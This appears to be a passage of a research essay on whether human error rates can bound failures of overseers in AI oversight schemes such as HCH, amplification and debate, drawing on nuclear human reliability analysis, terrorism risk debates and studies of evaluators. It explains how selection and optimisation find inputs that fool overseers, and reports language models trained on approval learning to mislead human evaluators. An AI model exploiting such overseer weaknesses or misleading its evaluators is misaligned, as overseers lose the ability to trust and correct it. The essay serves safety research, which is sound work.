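The rate would have to be about 6 in 10 billion for an even chance of no failures in that tree. That is 16,000 times lower than the lowest rate in Boring's range.

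People tend to underestimate how quickly small error rates add up. According to Panko, many people who hear that 5% of formulas are wrong think there is only a 15% or 20% chance of an error somewhere in the spreadsheet. The chance is 40% with ten formulas and over 99% with a hundred. Panko also reports that when auditors and other inspectors spent several days on each of 85 spreadsheets in real use, they found errors in 94% of them.

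The formula gives the chance of a failure somewhere in the tree, not the chance of a wrong final answer. Hugh may notice that a wrong subanswer conflicts with another one, or he may not need it. But a single failure could make the final answer wrong if it produced a message that persuaded every copy above it. The proportion of failures that reach the top depends on how the copies combine and check one another's answers, which an HEP doesn't measure.

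Copies of Hugh also wouldn't fail independently, which makes it less likely that any copy fails but much harder to correct the failures that do happen. Suppose 1,000 copies receive the same question and each has a failure rate of 0.0004. If their failures are independent, there is about a one in three chance that at least one copy is wrong, but the others will almost certainly outvote him. If they all fail together, the chance of any failure is only 0.0004, but then all 1,000 are wrong and a vote can't correct the error.

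Training can change the failure rate too. In amplification, a practical scheme related to HCH, a person answers a hard question with the help of several copies of an AI model. Developers train the model to imitate the combined answers, then repeat the process with the improved model. If each answer depends on ten subanswers and a single bad subanswer spoils it, a failure rate of 1% becomes nearly 10% after one round.

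In *Announcing the Farlamp project*, Richard Möhn, an independent researcher with funding from Christiano, described a plan to study this problem by introducing overseer failures into an existing amplification system and seeing how they affected its overall failure rate. In his first experiments, with a tiny model and easy tasks, the model learned to be more reliable than the overseer it learned from. Möhn found this encouraging, but said his other results either confirmed what he already understood about the system or were useless because of his own mistakes.

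The encouraging result is plausible for rare, random errors, because a model that learns the usual answer will not reproduce many of them. If the overseer makes the same mistake every time, the model has no better answer to learn. Möhn left AI alignment research in 2020 before finishing the project.

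## Why an average error rate does not limit failure on chosen inputs

Let f(x) be the chance that an overseer fails on the input x, and let μ(x) be the share of his ordinary work that x makes up. His HEP, p, is the average of f over μ:

p = μ(x₁)f(x₁) + μ(x₂)f(x₂) + μ(x₃)f(x₃) + …

An analyst who knows that p is 0.001 knows how many failures to expect in ordinary work, but not how those failures are spread over the inputs. If the spread is uneven, anyone who chooses the input can pick one on which failure is more likely.

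### Two overseers with the same error rate

Suppose Ruth and Martin both check prescriptions, and each makes a mistake on 1 in 1,000. Ruth's attention lapses at random, so f(x) is 0.001 for every prescription. Martin's attention never lapses, but he has confused two drugs with similar names. He gets every prescription for one of them wrong, and those make up 1 in 1,000 of the prescriptions he checks. So f(x) is 1 for those prescriptions and 0 for all the others.

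Over 100,000 prescriptions, Ruth and Martin will each make about 100 mistakes, with the same scatter around 100. A manager who only counts attempts and failures can't tell them apart, however long she counts. She could tell them apart by handing back the prescriptions each of them got wrong, because Ruth would get nearly all of hers right the second time and Martin would get all of his wrong again.

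Suppose someone wants to get a wrong prescription through. Choosing it carefully doesn't help him against Ruth, and he would need about 700 attempts for an even chance of success. But he only has to learn about the two drugs to get a wrong prescription past Martin every time.

Real people are somewhere in between. An average error rate of p limits how common the bad inputs can be, because inputs with a failure rate of at least t can't make up more than p/t of ordinary work. If p is 0.001, inputs on which the overseer fails at least half the time make up no more than 1 in 500. But an opponent who can choose the input may need only one of these.

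### How much selection it takes

An average error rate still gives some protection against a weak opponent. Suppose he replaces the ordinary mix μ with another mix, ν, that makes no input more than C times as likely as it was. Then ν(x) ≤ Cμ(x) for every x, and so

failure rate under ν = ν(x₁)f(x₁) + ν(x₂)f(x₂) + … ≤ C[μ(x₁)f(x₁) + μ(x₂)f(x₂) + …] = Cp

If C is 5 and p is 0.001, the overseer fails at most 5 times in 1,000. Once C reaches 1/p, the limit is 1, which is uninformative because no failure rate can exceed 1.

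For p = 0.001, this happens at C = 1,000, which is only about 10 bits of selection, where each bit doubles C. A writer who makes ten yes-or-no choices about the wording of a document is choosing among 1,024 versions.

If a search draws n candidates from ordinary work and keeps one, C is at most n. This is because the chance that the search keeps x can't be higher than the chance that x is among the candidates, which is at most nμ(x). The table assumes that the search recognises a bad input for Martin whenever it draws one.

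| Candidates | Bits of selection | Limit on the failure rate | Ruth | Martin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.99995 |

Martin's failure rate stays close to the limit until the limit reaches 1, so an analyst who knows only p cannot give a better general bound.

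More careful overseers give only limited protection against chosen inputs. HEART's nominal rate for highly practised work, 0.0004, raises the selection needed from 10 bits to 11.3. At 1 in 100,000, the bottom of Boring's range, it is 16.6 bits. Each tenfold cut in the error rate could take years of training and redesign, but the search then has to go through only ten times as many candidates, which may take very little computing.

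The limit also disappears if the opponent uses an input that never occurs in ordinary work, since no value of C is then large enough. Almost the same is true of any particular long text. The exact wording of a three-page argument is so unlikely under μ that C is extremely large, even if the argument is innocent and Hugh would judge it correctly. A limit of 1 therefore means only that the overseer's average error rate can't rule out failure, not that he will fail.

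### Christiano's measure of complexity

Christiano worked out a similar measure when he asked how secure a group of people could be against messages designed to corrupt them. He defined the complexity of a query Q as

k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

so a query that turns up once in 1,000 draws has a complexity of about 10 bits. For a whole mix of queries ν, he used the largest value of log(ν(Q)/μ(Q)) for any Q, which is the logarithm of the smallest possible C. Informally, it measures how many queries someone would have to draw from μ to get one from ν.

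His μ is the distribution of queries he imagined producing if he asked himself to pick one at random, using any strategy that wasn't actively malicious. He might sometimes write down a random string, and sometimes ask about an event in his life. Half the time, he would make up a random question and then take one of the subquestions that came up in answering it. An HEP from a pharmacy or a control room is an average over the different mix of questions people meet at work, so it can't be used directly in the formula with this μ.

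Christiano included subquestions because he hoped that a group could answer a complex query by splitting it into simpler ones. Suppose each question has 16 subquestions. Each subquestion then gets at least 1/32 of the question's probability, since this strategy applies half the time. If 64 equally likely questions all lead to the same subquestion, it is at least twice as likely as any one of them, which makes it at least one bit simpler. "When did this happen?" might be such a subquestion, because it comes up in questions about the Great Depression, the Spanish flu and many other things. A subquestion that only one question leads to may be no simpler than that question. Christiano thought this definition was certainly not the right one and expected that researchers could improve on it.

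He also suggested allowing for small departures from the bound. If ν differs from a mix that satisfies the bound by at most δ in the probability of any event, the failure rate is at most Cp + δ. With this allowance, a single unusual input doesn't make the limit useless if the opponent would seldom choose that input.

### Chance lapses and attacks

Christiano distinguishes two ways a well-meaning person could stop cooperating. One is a chance lapse. He imagines that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. The other, which he calls an attack, is a series of messages, such as a clever argument, that persuades him to sabotage the work.

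Extra copies protect a group against lapses. If each of three copies lapses independently with probability one in a million, two or more lapse together about 3 times in a trillion. In Christiano's scheme, three copies discuss a decision, propose one action each, and then vote on which proposals to approve. The scheme works only if the copies that haven't lapsed can recognise a good proposal better than chance. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and the copies can't agree on which are good, the failure rate stays at 1%.

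Extra copies of an overseer don't help against an attack, because ten copies that read the same argument will all change sides. Lapses are like Ruth's mistakes and attacks are like Martin's, although Martin is only confused and still means well.

A commenter asked where a lapse would come from if it didn't depend on the input. A failure that looks random may depend on something nobody recorded. Suppose Ruth's attention lapses mostly at three in the morning. Her failures look random to a manager who sees only the prescriptions. But the hour is part of the input for someone who can choose when to hand in a prescription, which makes Ruth a little like Martin.

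### ATHEANA and error-forcing contexts

Nuclear engineers had already come to a similar view by studying accidents. Forester, Cooper and colleagues (2009), in *An Overview of the Evolution of Human Reliability Analysis*, argue that serious accidents happen more often when several things go wrong together and leave competent people with a false picture of what is happening than when careless operators make random slips. At Three Mile Island, a light in the control room showed the signal sent to a valve, not whether the valve had moved. In 1982, ice on a pressure probe made the instruments on an Air Florida jet show more thrust than the engines were producing. The crew didn't add enough thrust in time, and the plane hit a bridge in Washington.

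In the 1990s, the NRC began to develop a method for finding such situations in advance, A Technique for Human Event Analysis, or ATHEANA. The NRC published a full version in 2000, with a structured search for "error-forcing contexts". These are combinations of plant conditions and performance shaping factors that make people more likely to act unsafely. The NRC's *ATHEANA User's Guide* (2007) gives the calculation for a single unsafe action. For each context, including the ordinary one, the analyst multiplies the probability of the context by the probability of the error in that context, and then adds up the results:

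P(error) = P(context 1) × P(error in context 1) + P(context 2) × P(error in context 2) + …

This is the average of f over μ, with contexts in place of inputs.

One of the guide's examples concerns bleed and feed, the emergency cooling that some of the Halden crews started late. Under the conditions an analyst would normally assume, the crew fails to start it with probability 0.005. But half the time there are also distracting alarms from minor faults, and a quarter of the crews are unusually slow and methodical. When a slow crew has to deal with the extra alarms, it fails with probability 0.3. If the two conditions are independent, they occur together 1 time in 8, and the overall probability of failure is

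0.875 × 0.005 + 0.125 × 0.3 ≈ 0.042

The rare combination accounts for about 90% of the risk, and an analyst who looked only at normal conditions would miss it. This is why the NRC recommends searching for such combinations.

Suppose a saboteur sets off the extra alarms while a slow crew is on shift. The weights of 0.875 and 0.125 no longer matter, and the crew's probability of failure is 0.3. When an opponent can pick any context, only the largest error probability in the sum matters. The saboteur has made this context 8 times as likely as usual, so by the bound, the failure rate can't exceed 8 × 0.042, or about 0.34.

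An opponent who can't tamper with the plant can still raise the chance of failure by choosing the moment. In another of the guide's examples, a steam valve sticks open and a worker has to close it by hand on the roof of the turbine building within 30 minutes. The roof has snow or ice on it for about 25% of the year, and about 20% of crews wait for a later step in the procedure before they call the worker, which can delay him by 10 to 15 minutes. Both happen together about 5% of the time, so an opponent who waits for a snowy day and a slow crew needs only about 4 bits of selection.

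### What the search leaves out

ATHEANA's search can easily produce more contexts than analysts have time to study, so the NRC tells them to drop some. A context that requires a failed indicator, a slow crew and a particular extra fault may be so unlikely that it adds almost nothing to the risk, even if the error probability in it is above 0.1. Dropping such contexts is sensible when analysts are studying accidents, but these are the contexts an opponent would want if he could bring about all three conditions. A team preparing for such an opponent could still use the search, but it would have to judge each context by how hard it is to arrange instead of how often it arises.

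When the method was new, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1999), which advises the NRC, praised its attention to context but had doubts about the numbers in *NUREG-1624, Revision 1, "Technical Basis and Implementation Guidelines"*. The committee thought analysts could estimate the likelihood of plant conditions, but that the probabilities of performance shaping factors were much harder to evaluate. It also found the main term, "error-forcing context", misleading, because the draft defined it as a context in which error is likely but elsewhere allowed that such a context might not make an error any more likely than usual.

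The difficulty with the probabilities of contexts matters less when an opponent picks the context, because his choice replaces them. The completeness of the analyst's list of contexts matters much more. If she overlooks a context that arises once in 100,000 accidents, her average is off by at most 0.00001, but an opponent who finds that context may succeed every time.

HRA can express certain failure. The NRC guide has experts estimate error probabilities together and suggests a scale from 0.001, for an action so easy that failure is almost inconceivable, to 1.0, where every crew would fail. An analyst can therefore assign a probability of 1 to Martin and the confusing prescription. But that 1 is the value of f for a single context, and she can assign it only after somebody has described that context to the experts. She can't infer from the overall rate of 0.001 that the context exists.

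### Irving's assumption about human error

Irving's proposal for debate starts from an average of this kind, then treats the errors as if an opponent had chosen where they occur. Debate is a form of oversight in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a claim and a human answers the small questions that the dispute comes down to. One debater, Alice, says the claim is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute her. The questions the human gets wrong make up at most a fraction ε of μ, but nobody knows which ones they are.

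To allow for this, Irving lets Bob mark some questions as rejected. Whenever the debate reaches one of them, Bob can replace the human's answer with anything he likes. The questions he marks may make up no more than ε of μ. If both debaters play perfectly, Alice can win only with an argument that survives any set of errors of that size. The protocol is therefore designed for an overseer like Martin, whose errors could be in the worst possible places, and doesn't rely on the human being like Ruth.

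The protection this gives depends on μ. Irving describes two candidates, the natural distribution of questions that people normally receive and the induced distribution of questions that reach the human once the debaters have learned to play well. He warns that the two could be extremely different, because trained debaters might concentrate on strange questions, most of which fall within a single ε-fraction of the natural distribution.

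Suppose the human's average error rate on natural questions, ε, is 0.001, and a debate ends in 20 questions for him. If they are typical natural questions, the chance that he gets at least one wrong is at most 2%. But if all 20 are about how an unusual alloy behaves in the cold, he could get every one wrong and still have an average error rate of 0.001, as long as such questions make up at most 0.1% of natural questions. The debaters would then have made them at least 1,000 times as common as they are in ordinary life.

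Using the induced distribution as μ would avoid that gap. Developers may not know the natural distribution, but they can also observe the induced one directly, because the trained debaters produce its questions. However, the human's error rate on those questions is then a new assumption, which records of his ordinary work don't support. The induced distribution also changes whenever the debaters improve, so an error rate that held before further training may not hold afterward.

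In practice, Bob's full list of rejected questions would be far too long to write down, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start, called Cliff, and asking Cliff about each question as it comes up. Cliff returns to the same saved state every time, so he can't change his policy halfway through. The developers sample questions from μ to check that Cliff doesn't reject too many. But Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving wasn't sure how to fix this.

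### The halting-oracle objection

A commenter doubted that many useful arguments could survive Bob's extra power. He replaced the human with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that always correctly determines whether a computer program will eventually stop. Alice and Bob debate whether a particular program stops. If μ gives every program equal weight, the programs relevant to this one are a tiny fraction of the total, so Bob can reject all of them and still stay below ε. Unless Alice can prove her claim without the oracle, she loses, even though the oracle is never wrong.

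The commenter noted that this requires Bob to choose his rejections after seeing the claim, and asked whether he does. He does in the version with Cliff, where the claim comes first. If Bob had to choose before seeing it, he would have to spread his rejections over every subject that might come up, which would make him much weaker. But the human's real errors don't depend on when Bob chooses. If the debaters happen to reach a subject on which the human is always wrong, making Bob choose early won't prevent the error.

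The objection is strongest for specialised claims. If Alice can reduce her case for the bridge to common questions, such as simple sums or whether one number is larger than another, Bob has to use much more of his allowance to reject them. She might also have several unrelated ways to support the same claim. If her case depends entirely on how one alloy behaves in the cold, she can do neither, and the assumption that errors are rare overall helps her very little.

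### Are the bad inputs too hard to find?

One reply is that an opponent has to find a bad input before he can use it. Christiano thought the difficulty of finding one mattered more than how common bad inputs were. If attacks are hard enough to find, nobody will ever find one, even if they exist. This is a reasonable standard for security, and people apply it to passwords.

An average error rate doesn't measure how hard it is to find an input that fools the overseer. Suppose a document fools him only if it has ten particular features, and each feature is as likely to be present as not. Then 1 document in 1,024 fools him, and an opponent who tries documents at random will need about 1,000 attempts. Now suppose each correct feature makes the overseer visibly less suspicious. The opponent can start with any document, change one feature at a time and keep the changes that help, so he needs about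 11 attempts. Documents that fool the overseer are as rare as before, so his human error probability is the same.

Some opponents, like the forger who knows what the pharmacist checks, hardly need to search. Experiments are needed to measure how much people's error rates rise when someone chooses the inputs.

Christiano planned to make the search harder by keeping complex inputs away from any single person. His example is an agent that goes wrong whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". If a separate copy handles each word and other copies combine only descriptions of the meaning, the group can understand the sentence without any copy seeing the whole phrase. An attacker then has to get a copy to come up with the phrase on its own, which is probably much harder.

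A misleading argument is harder to handle this way, because someone eventually has to judge whether one step follows from another. Other copies could review the reasoning behind that judgement. Christiano conceded that an argument might convince them at every level of review, and he wasn't sure whether it would then count as a flaw. He later added that splitting up the input this way can't work on its own.

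Under the plan, the group would also lose some of a person's abilities. A person who knows French can translate a sentence that he couldn't translate well one word at a time, because much of his skill only works on whole sentences. Christiano accepted this loss. In effect, he wanted to replace the overseer with a more limited one who can respond only to the billion most common queries. It is an open question whether many copies of that limited overseer could still solve hard problems.

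Even then, a low HEP wouldn't show that the short list was safe. Suppose the billion queries are equally common and the overseer's error rate on them is 0.001. He could still fail every time on a million of them. Only an error rate below 1 in a billion would rule out a query on which he always fails. So the case for security has to rest on a search for attacks, which Christiano also proposed, or on an understanding of why simple queries are safe.

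### Copies that mean well

Another reply is that HCH has no opponents, since every copy of Hugh wants to help the copy above him and none is looking for questions that will defeat the others. As long as the original question comes from someone honest, this removes the forger and makes the induced distribution much less worrying than it would be in a debate.

A copy who isn't trying to deceive anyone can still select an argument that fools Hugh. Suppose a copy has to find out whether the footbridge is safe. He collects 10,000 arguments that it is and passes on the most convincing one. If the bridge is safe, this may work very well, since sound arguments will often be among the most convincing. If it isn't, all 10,000 arguments are flawed. Hugh might spot the flaw in 999 out of 1,000, but the copy will almost certainly find one that gets past him and send it up the tree.

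Christiano recognised the same danger. He worried that a group might favour behaviours that spread easily through it, and that some of these could become powerful and uncooperative. He also described a group that asks what the user wants and then which behaviour is best by those values. Each question is harmless on its own, but asking both can start a search that nobody in the group would have chosen to run.

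Smaller searches are safer, since a copy who considers only ten arguments raises the limit on Hugh's failure rate only from 0.001 to 0.01. But the effect can multiply from level to level. If each copy passes up the best of the ten arguments he receives, two levels can make a bad argument 100 times as likely to arrive as in an ordinary draw. Ten levels, as in the tree that cousin_it described, can make it 10 billion times as likely, which is about 33 bits of selection.

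## Human error rates when someone chooses the input

Cp is an upper bound on an overseer's failure rate when someone selects the inputs. Measuring how much selection actually raises the rate requires experiments, and the useful ones test people on both ordinary and chosen inputs. HRA is of little use here, partly because its founders decided to exclude deliberate harm.

### Malicious operators and deceived ones

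Swain and Guttmann exclude malevolent behaviour and list plant security among the tasks they didn't study, so their tables don't give the probability that an operator will sabotage a pump.

An honest operator who has been deceived is a different case. Suppose a saboteur rewires a gauge so that it shows a full tank, and the operator shuts off the water supply. The operator meant to do the right thing and failed, which fits the handbook's definition of an error. But the nominal rate for misreading a meter, 0.003, doesn't apply, because he read the gauge correctly. The analyst needs the probability that he will notice something wrong with the gauge, which depends on how well the saboteur did the job. She also needs the probability that someone will tamper with the gauge, which she can't get from records of accidental gauge failures.

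A deceived overseer falls within the scope of human reliability analysis (HRA), but its data don't cover such a person. Even for an open physical attack on a nuclear plant, analysts have to modify the existing methods, partly because guards and reactor operators would be under extreme stress.

### Can an attack have a probability?

Risk analysts have argued about a similar problem in counter-terrorism. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Department of Homeland Security adopted probabilistic risk assessment, the framework HRA was built for. The department calculated risk by multiplying the probability of an attack, the probability that the attack succeeds and the damage it would do. Ezell and colleagues defended this approach in 2010, arguing that every probability depends on what the analyst knows, and that in this respect there is "no fundamental difference" between terrorism and natural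 or engineered hazards.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that attackers act on their own information, which may be better than the defender's. In one example, an attacker will strike port A or port B. As far as anyone knows, an attack on A would succeed with probability 0.3 and an attack on B with probability 0.6. A successful attack on an undefended port kills a million people. The defender can protect one port heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or both ports lightly, which cuts them to 200,000 at either port.

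If the attacker knows only what the defender knows, he will choose B, and the defender should spend everything on B. But the attacker may be able to find out in advance whether an attack on B would work, and try A if it wouldn't. In that case, protecting B alone saves an expected 540,000 lives, while protecting both ports saves 576,000. The defender has the same information in both cases, but the best decision changes because of what the attacker might learn.

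Brown and Cox also consider an attacker who can research both ports. On their figures, the expected deaths in the worst of the three cases are 342,000 if the defender protects only B and 144,000 if he protects both. When the defender can't tell what the attacker knows, they recommend choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss. Irving's debate protocol is similarly cautious, since it lets Bob place the human's errors where they do the most damage.

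Another of their examples is closer to an overseer's error record. The table shows an invented history of two kinds of attack.

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B is about twice as likely as A to succeed for either group. A defender who sees only the totals will think he is four times as vulnerable to A as to B, but only because elite attackers nearly always chose A. If he strengthens his defences against A and the attackers switch to B, each group's success rate will roughly double. A pharmacist's record against forgers could mislead her manager in the same way, because it covers only the forgeries people happened to try.

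The best argument for Ezell's side is that these examples show bad probability estimates, not a problem with using probabilities. Brown and Cox use probabilities to calculate that protecting both ports is better, and they accept that a defender can model what an attacker might learn. Ezell wrote in a letter that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. He also doubted that methods illustrated with toy examples would work on real problems. Because a government has to divide its budget somehow, using a rough estimate may be better than using none.

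Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts can't account for a fact that only the attacker knows. They added that an estimate can become wrong because the attacker learns of it. For example, an attacker who learns how the defender has ranked five possible attacks may avoid the top two because the defender will be ready for them, so the attacks ranked most likely won't happen. Estimates of pump failure don't have this problem, because pumps don't react to them.

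Both sides have a point, and which point matters more depends on whether the defender can list what the attacker might know. The defender in the ports example can, but a designer who relies on an overseer usually can't, because she would have to know the overseer's blind spots, and if she knew them she could probably correct them.

### An opponent that practised on a model of people

An opponent can sometimes influence a person without having access to them. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) had people choose repeatedly between two squares on a screen. After each choice, a smiling or sad face showed whether they had earned a reward. A program decided in advance which squares would give a reward on each turn, with the goal of making people prefer one particular square. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't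 simply assign more to that one.

Dezfouli and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the choices of 484 people who had played without an opponent. They then trained the program against this network and tested it on 157 new people recruited online. These people chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards. The network had chosen it 76.4% of the time, so the program lost only some of its influence with real people. Opponents built the same way also succeeded in a test of response inhibition and in a social exchange game.

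This is weak evidence about a careful overseer. The players made simple choices from feedback, with no argument to examine and no way to check how the program assigned the rewards. Choosing the target square also wasn't a mistake in the usual sense, so 70% isn't an error rate.

The way the program learned is more relevant, because it practised only on a model built from records of ordinary behaviour. Someone with enough records of an overseer's past answers may likewise be able to search for bad inputs without the overseer seeing the failed attempts. The search would then avoid a risk that comes with guessing a password, the previous section's comparison. A login page can lock out anyone who guesses wrong too often, and an overseer who saw a few clumsy attempts might similarly become suspicious.

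### Answers trained to win approval

Language models provide a closer test. Developers often train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people approve of. Having people judge every answer would cost too much, so the reward usually comes from a substitute that imitates their verdicts. In effect, the training searches for answers that win approval, and some of these will be wrong.

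Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people judged a model's answers before and after this training. They used 250 questions for each of two tasks:

- In the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. They could see the passage, the model's choice and its argument for that choice. Most of the evaluators described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students.
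- In the programming task, 10 students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run it on test cases of their own.

Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts. None of them judged the same question twice or knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two sources of reward, one based on people's verdicts on similar answers and the other on general preferences collected from a public website. The last two columns of the table cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

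| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate before | After | Wrong answers approved before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar answers | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training mainly made the models more convincing and barely improved their accuracy. In the first row, the evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on a choice between two answers, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

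The evaluators kept trying after the model was trained. In the reading task, they used the full three minutes both before and after training. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests. Yet between 71% and 90% of them did worse after the model's training, depending on the comparison. Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct. When those models were wrong, they misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not the training method itself.

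A second evaluator might not have helped much, because in the programming task evaluators' verdicts correlated more strongly with one another (0.63) than with whether the program was correct (0.49). The evaluators were probably making many of the same mistakes, as an analyst using THERP's levels of dependence would expect. A software detector did little better than chance on the trained model's programs, although it was modelled on one that had been almost perfect at spotting deliberately planted flaws.

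These evaluators were motivated and knew an answer might be wrong, but they were short of time and were not warned that some of the answers came from a model trained to win approval. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words, which few people can read in three minutes. Their error rate was therefore very high even before the model had that training. They approved 41% to 47% of the wrong answers, and the people checking spreadsheets in Panko's compilation missed errors about as often.

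An overseer with a whole afternoon would almost certainly make fewer mistakes. People without a time limit supplied the correct answers for the reading task, so the questions are answerable. More time might also shrink the difference that training made if the trained arguments work mostly because readers are rushed, but this is less clear. If the arguments contain flaws that readers also miss on a second reading, the overseer could still approve many of them, and with more confidence.

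The increase from 41.0% to 65.1% also required very little selection. It multiplies the rate by about 1.6, which by the bound takes less than one bit. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what strong selection could do. The models had about 7 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and nobody had set out to make them deceptive.

### When bad inputs are rare

Someone who chooses the inputs may also control how often a bad one arrives. A forger can hand the pharmacist ten false prescriptions in a morning or one a year. A pharmacist who finds forgeries every day will probably check later prescriptions more carefully, so spacing out the forgeries gives the forger an advantage.

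Swain and Guttmann's handbook allows for this kind of decline in attention. It describes a vigilance effect in passive tasks where there is rarely anything to notice. It also lowers the estimated chance that an inspector who walks around the plant once a day will recognise an abnormal item on successive days. A related problem affects the checker in Bell and Swain's generator example, who expects the switch to be right.

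This complicates the bound from the previous section, which treats f(x) as a fixed property of the input x. If bad inputs become rarer and the overseer relaxes, f(x) rises for the same x. The same effect makes planted tests harder to interpret. Suppose an overseer misses 10% of flawed documents in a test where half the documents are flawed, but 30% in ordinary work, where only 1 in 1,000 is. A manager who relies on the test will underestimate the overseer's miss rate in ordinary work by a factor of three.

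### Where people held up

People are sometimes hard to fool. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues gave more than 420 people questions from nine sources, three of which test whether someone can detect deception. The participants were recruited online and weren't specialists, but in those three the task was to spot deception, so they had some warning. The table compares their accuracy with that of a language model, GPT-5-mini, on about 60 questions from each source.

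| Source of the questions | One person | Majority vote | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda | 77.8% | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| Web of Lies | 73.3% | 73.3% | 81.7% |
| SHADE-Arena | 43.8% | 42.2% | 57.8% |

People did relatively well at detecting deception on Hidden Agenda, where their majority vote got one more question right than the model did. Over all the sources in the main comparison, the model was ahead by 19 percentage points. People did much worse on SHADE-Arena, where voting made no real difference. A single figure for how well people detect deception would hide most of this variation.

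Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, for the questions on which it was least confident. This raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain wasn't statistically significant. This kind of help therefore gives an overseer little protection when the helper is wrong, and even less when the helper is trying to deceive him.

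Splitting the questions into smaller ones helped with several kinds of problem but failed on all three deception sources. Xu and colleagues think the smaller questions were probably about what a conversation said rather than whether the AI in it was being deceptive. This is a bad sign for Christiano's hope of protecting an overseer by dividing up complex inputs, although his scheme would use far more people and divide the inputs far more carefully.

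People also resist some attacks that defeat machines. Small changes to a picture can make image-recognition software misidentify it. According to *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, such changes affect people's identification of images far less than machines', though they can still alter what people perceive. The changes were designed to fool machines, so the result doesn't show how well people would resist changes designed to fool them.

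### Failure that depends on the opponent

It is hard to give an overseer a single failure rate for chosen inputs, partly because the rate depends on the attacker's patience. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who waits for a day when his chance of success is above some threshold. A patient attacker sets a higher threshold than an impatient one and succeeds more often against the same defences.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, propose stating the chance of successful oversight as a function of how capable the two sides are. They point out that safety standards for other dangerous technologies are numerical, such as the American limit of 1 in 10,000 per year for damage to a reactor core. They treat oversight as a game and give each side an Elo rating, the measure of strength that chess players use. If the overseer's rating is G and the opponent's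 is H, then

probability that oversight fails = 1 / (1 + 10^((G − H)/400))

The table applies this formula to one overseer as his opponents get stronger.

| Overseer's lead in Elo points | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| 1,200 | 0.001 |
| 800 | 0.01 |
| 400 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0.5 |
| −400 | 0.91 |

Under this formula, an overseer who fails 1 time in 1,000 against a weak opponent would fail half the time against one rated 1,200 points higher, even if he were just as careful. His HEP depends on the opponent's skill as well as his own, so an estimate of it goes out of date whenever the opponent improves.

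Engels and colleagues then examined how a language model's ratings in four games change with its general ability, as measured by its rating on a public website where people compare models' answers. They expected skill at a game to be flat below some minimum ability, rise steadily and then level off once further ability stopped helping. The opponent's advantage depended heavily on the game. In debates on one set of questions, more capable judges did better, while the debaters' general ability made little difference. When the opponent had to hide a flaw in a computer program, extra ability helped the opponent more than the overseer. This was mainly because more capable models were more likely to produce a flaw that worked, not because their flaws were harder to spot.

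Engels and colleagues also calculated how often oversight would succeed if trusted models supervised slightly stronger ones, which then supervised models stronger still. If the final model were 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, the whole chain would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% with the hidden flaws and 9.4% in a role-played escape by an AI system. Every player was a language model, so these figures aren't human error rates. They also note that the hidden flaws were often obvious to people.

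A rating could still describe a human overseer better than a constant, provided someone tested him against opponents of many strengths. But it can't represent everything that matters about an opponent. Martin, the checker who confuses two drugs, might have an excellent rating after a thousand games against clever forgers who never tried either drug. A much weaker forger who knew about the confusion would beat him every time.

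## How much testing can show about very rare failures

Martin's manager might discover his confusion before a forger does if she tests him on enough prescriptions. A test of 1,000 random prescriptions has a 37% chance of including none for the drug he gets wrong, so he could easily get a perfect score. With 3,000 prescriptions, that chance falls to 5%.

Statisticians call the general result the rule of three. If a person fails each trial independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. This equals 0.05 when

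p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, an analyst can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) for surgeons who have more than 30 cases and haven't yet seen a particular complication.

To show that an overseer's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a mistake. If each question takes ten minutes, the test takes two and a half years of full-time work. If each takes a day, as in the version of HCH that cousin_it described, the test takes about 120 years. A single mistake raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials. To be likely to pass without a mistake, the overseer has to fail much less often than 1 time in 10,000. Even someone who fails 1 time in 30,000 has a 63% chance of making at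 least one mistake in 30,000 trials.

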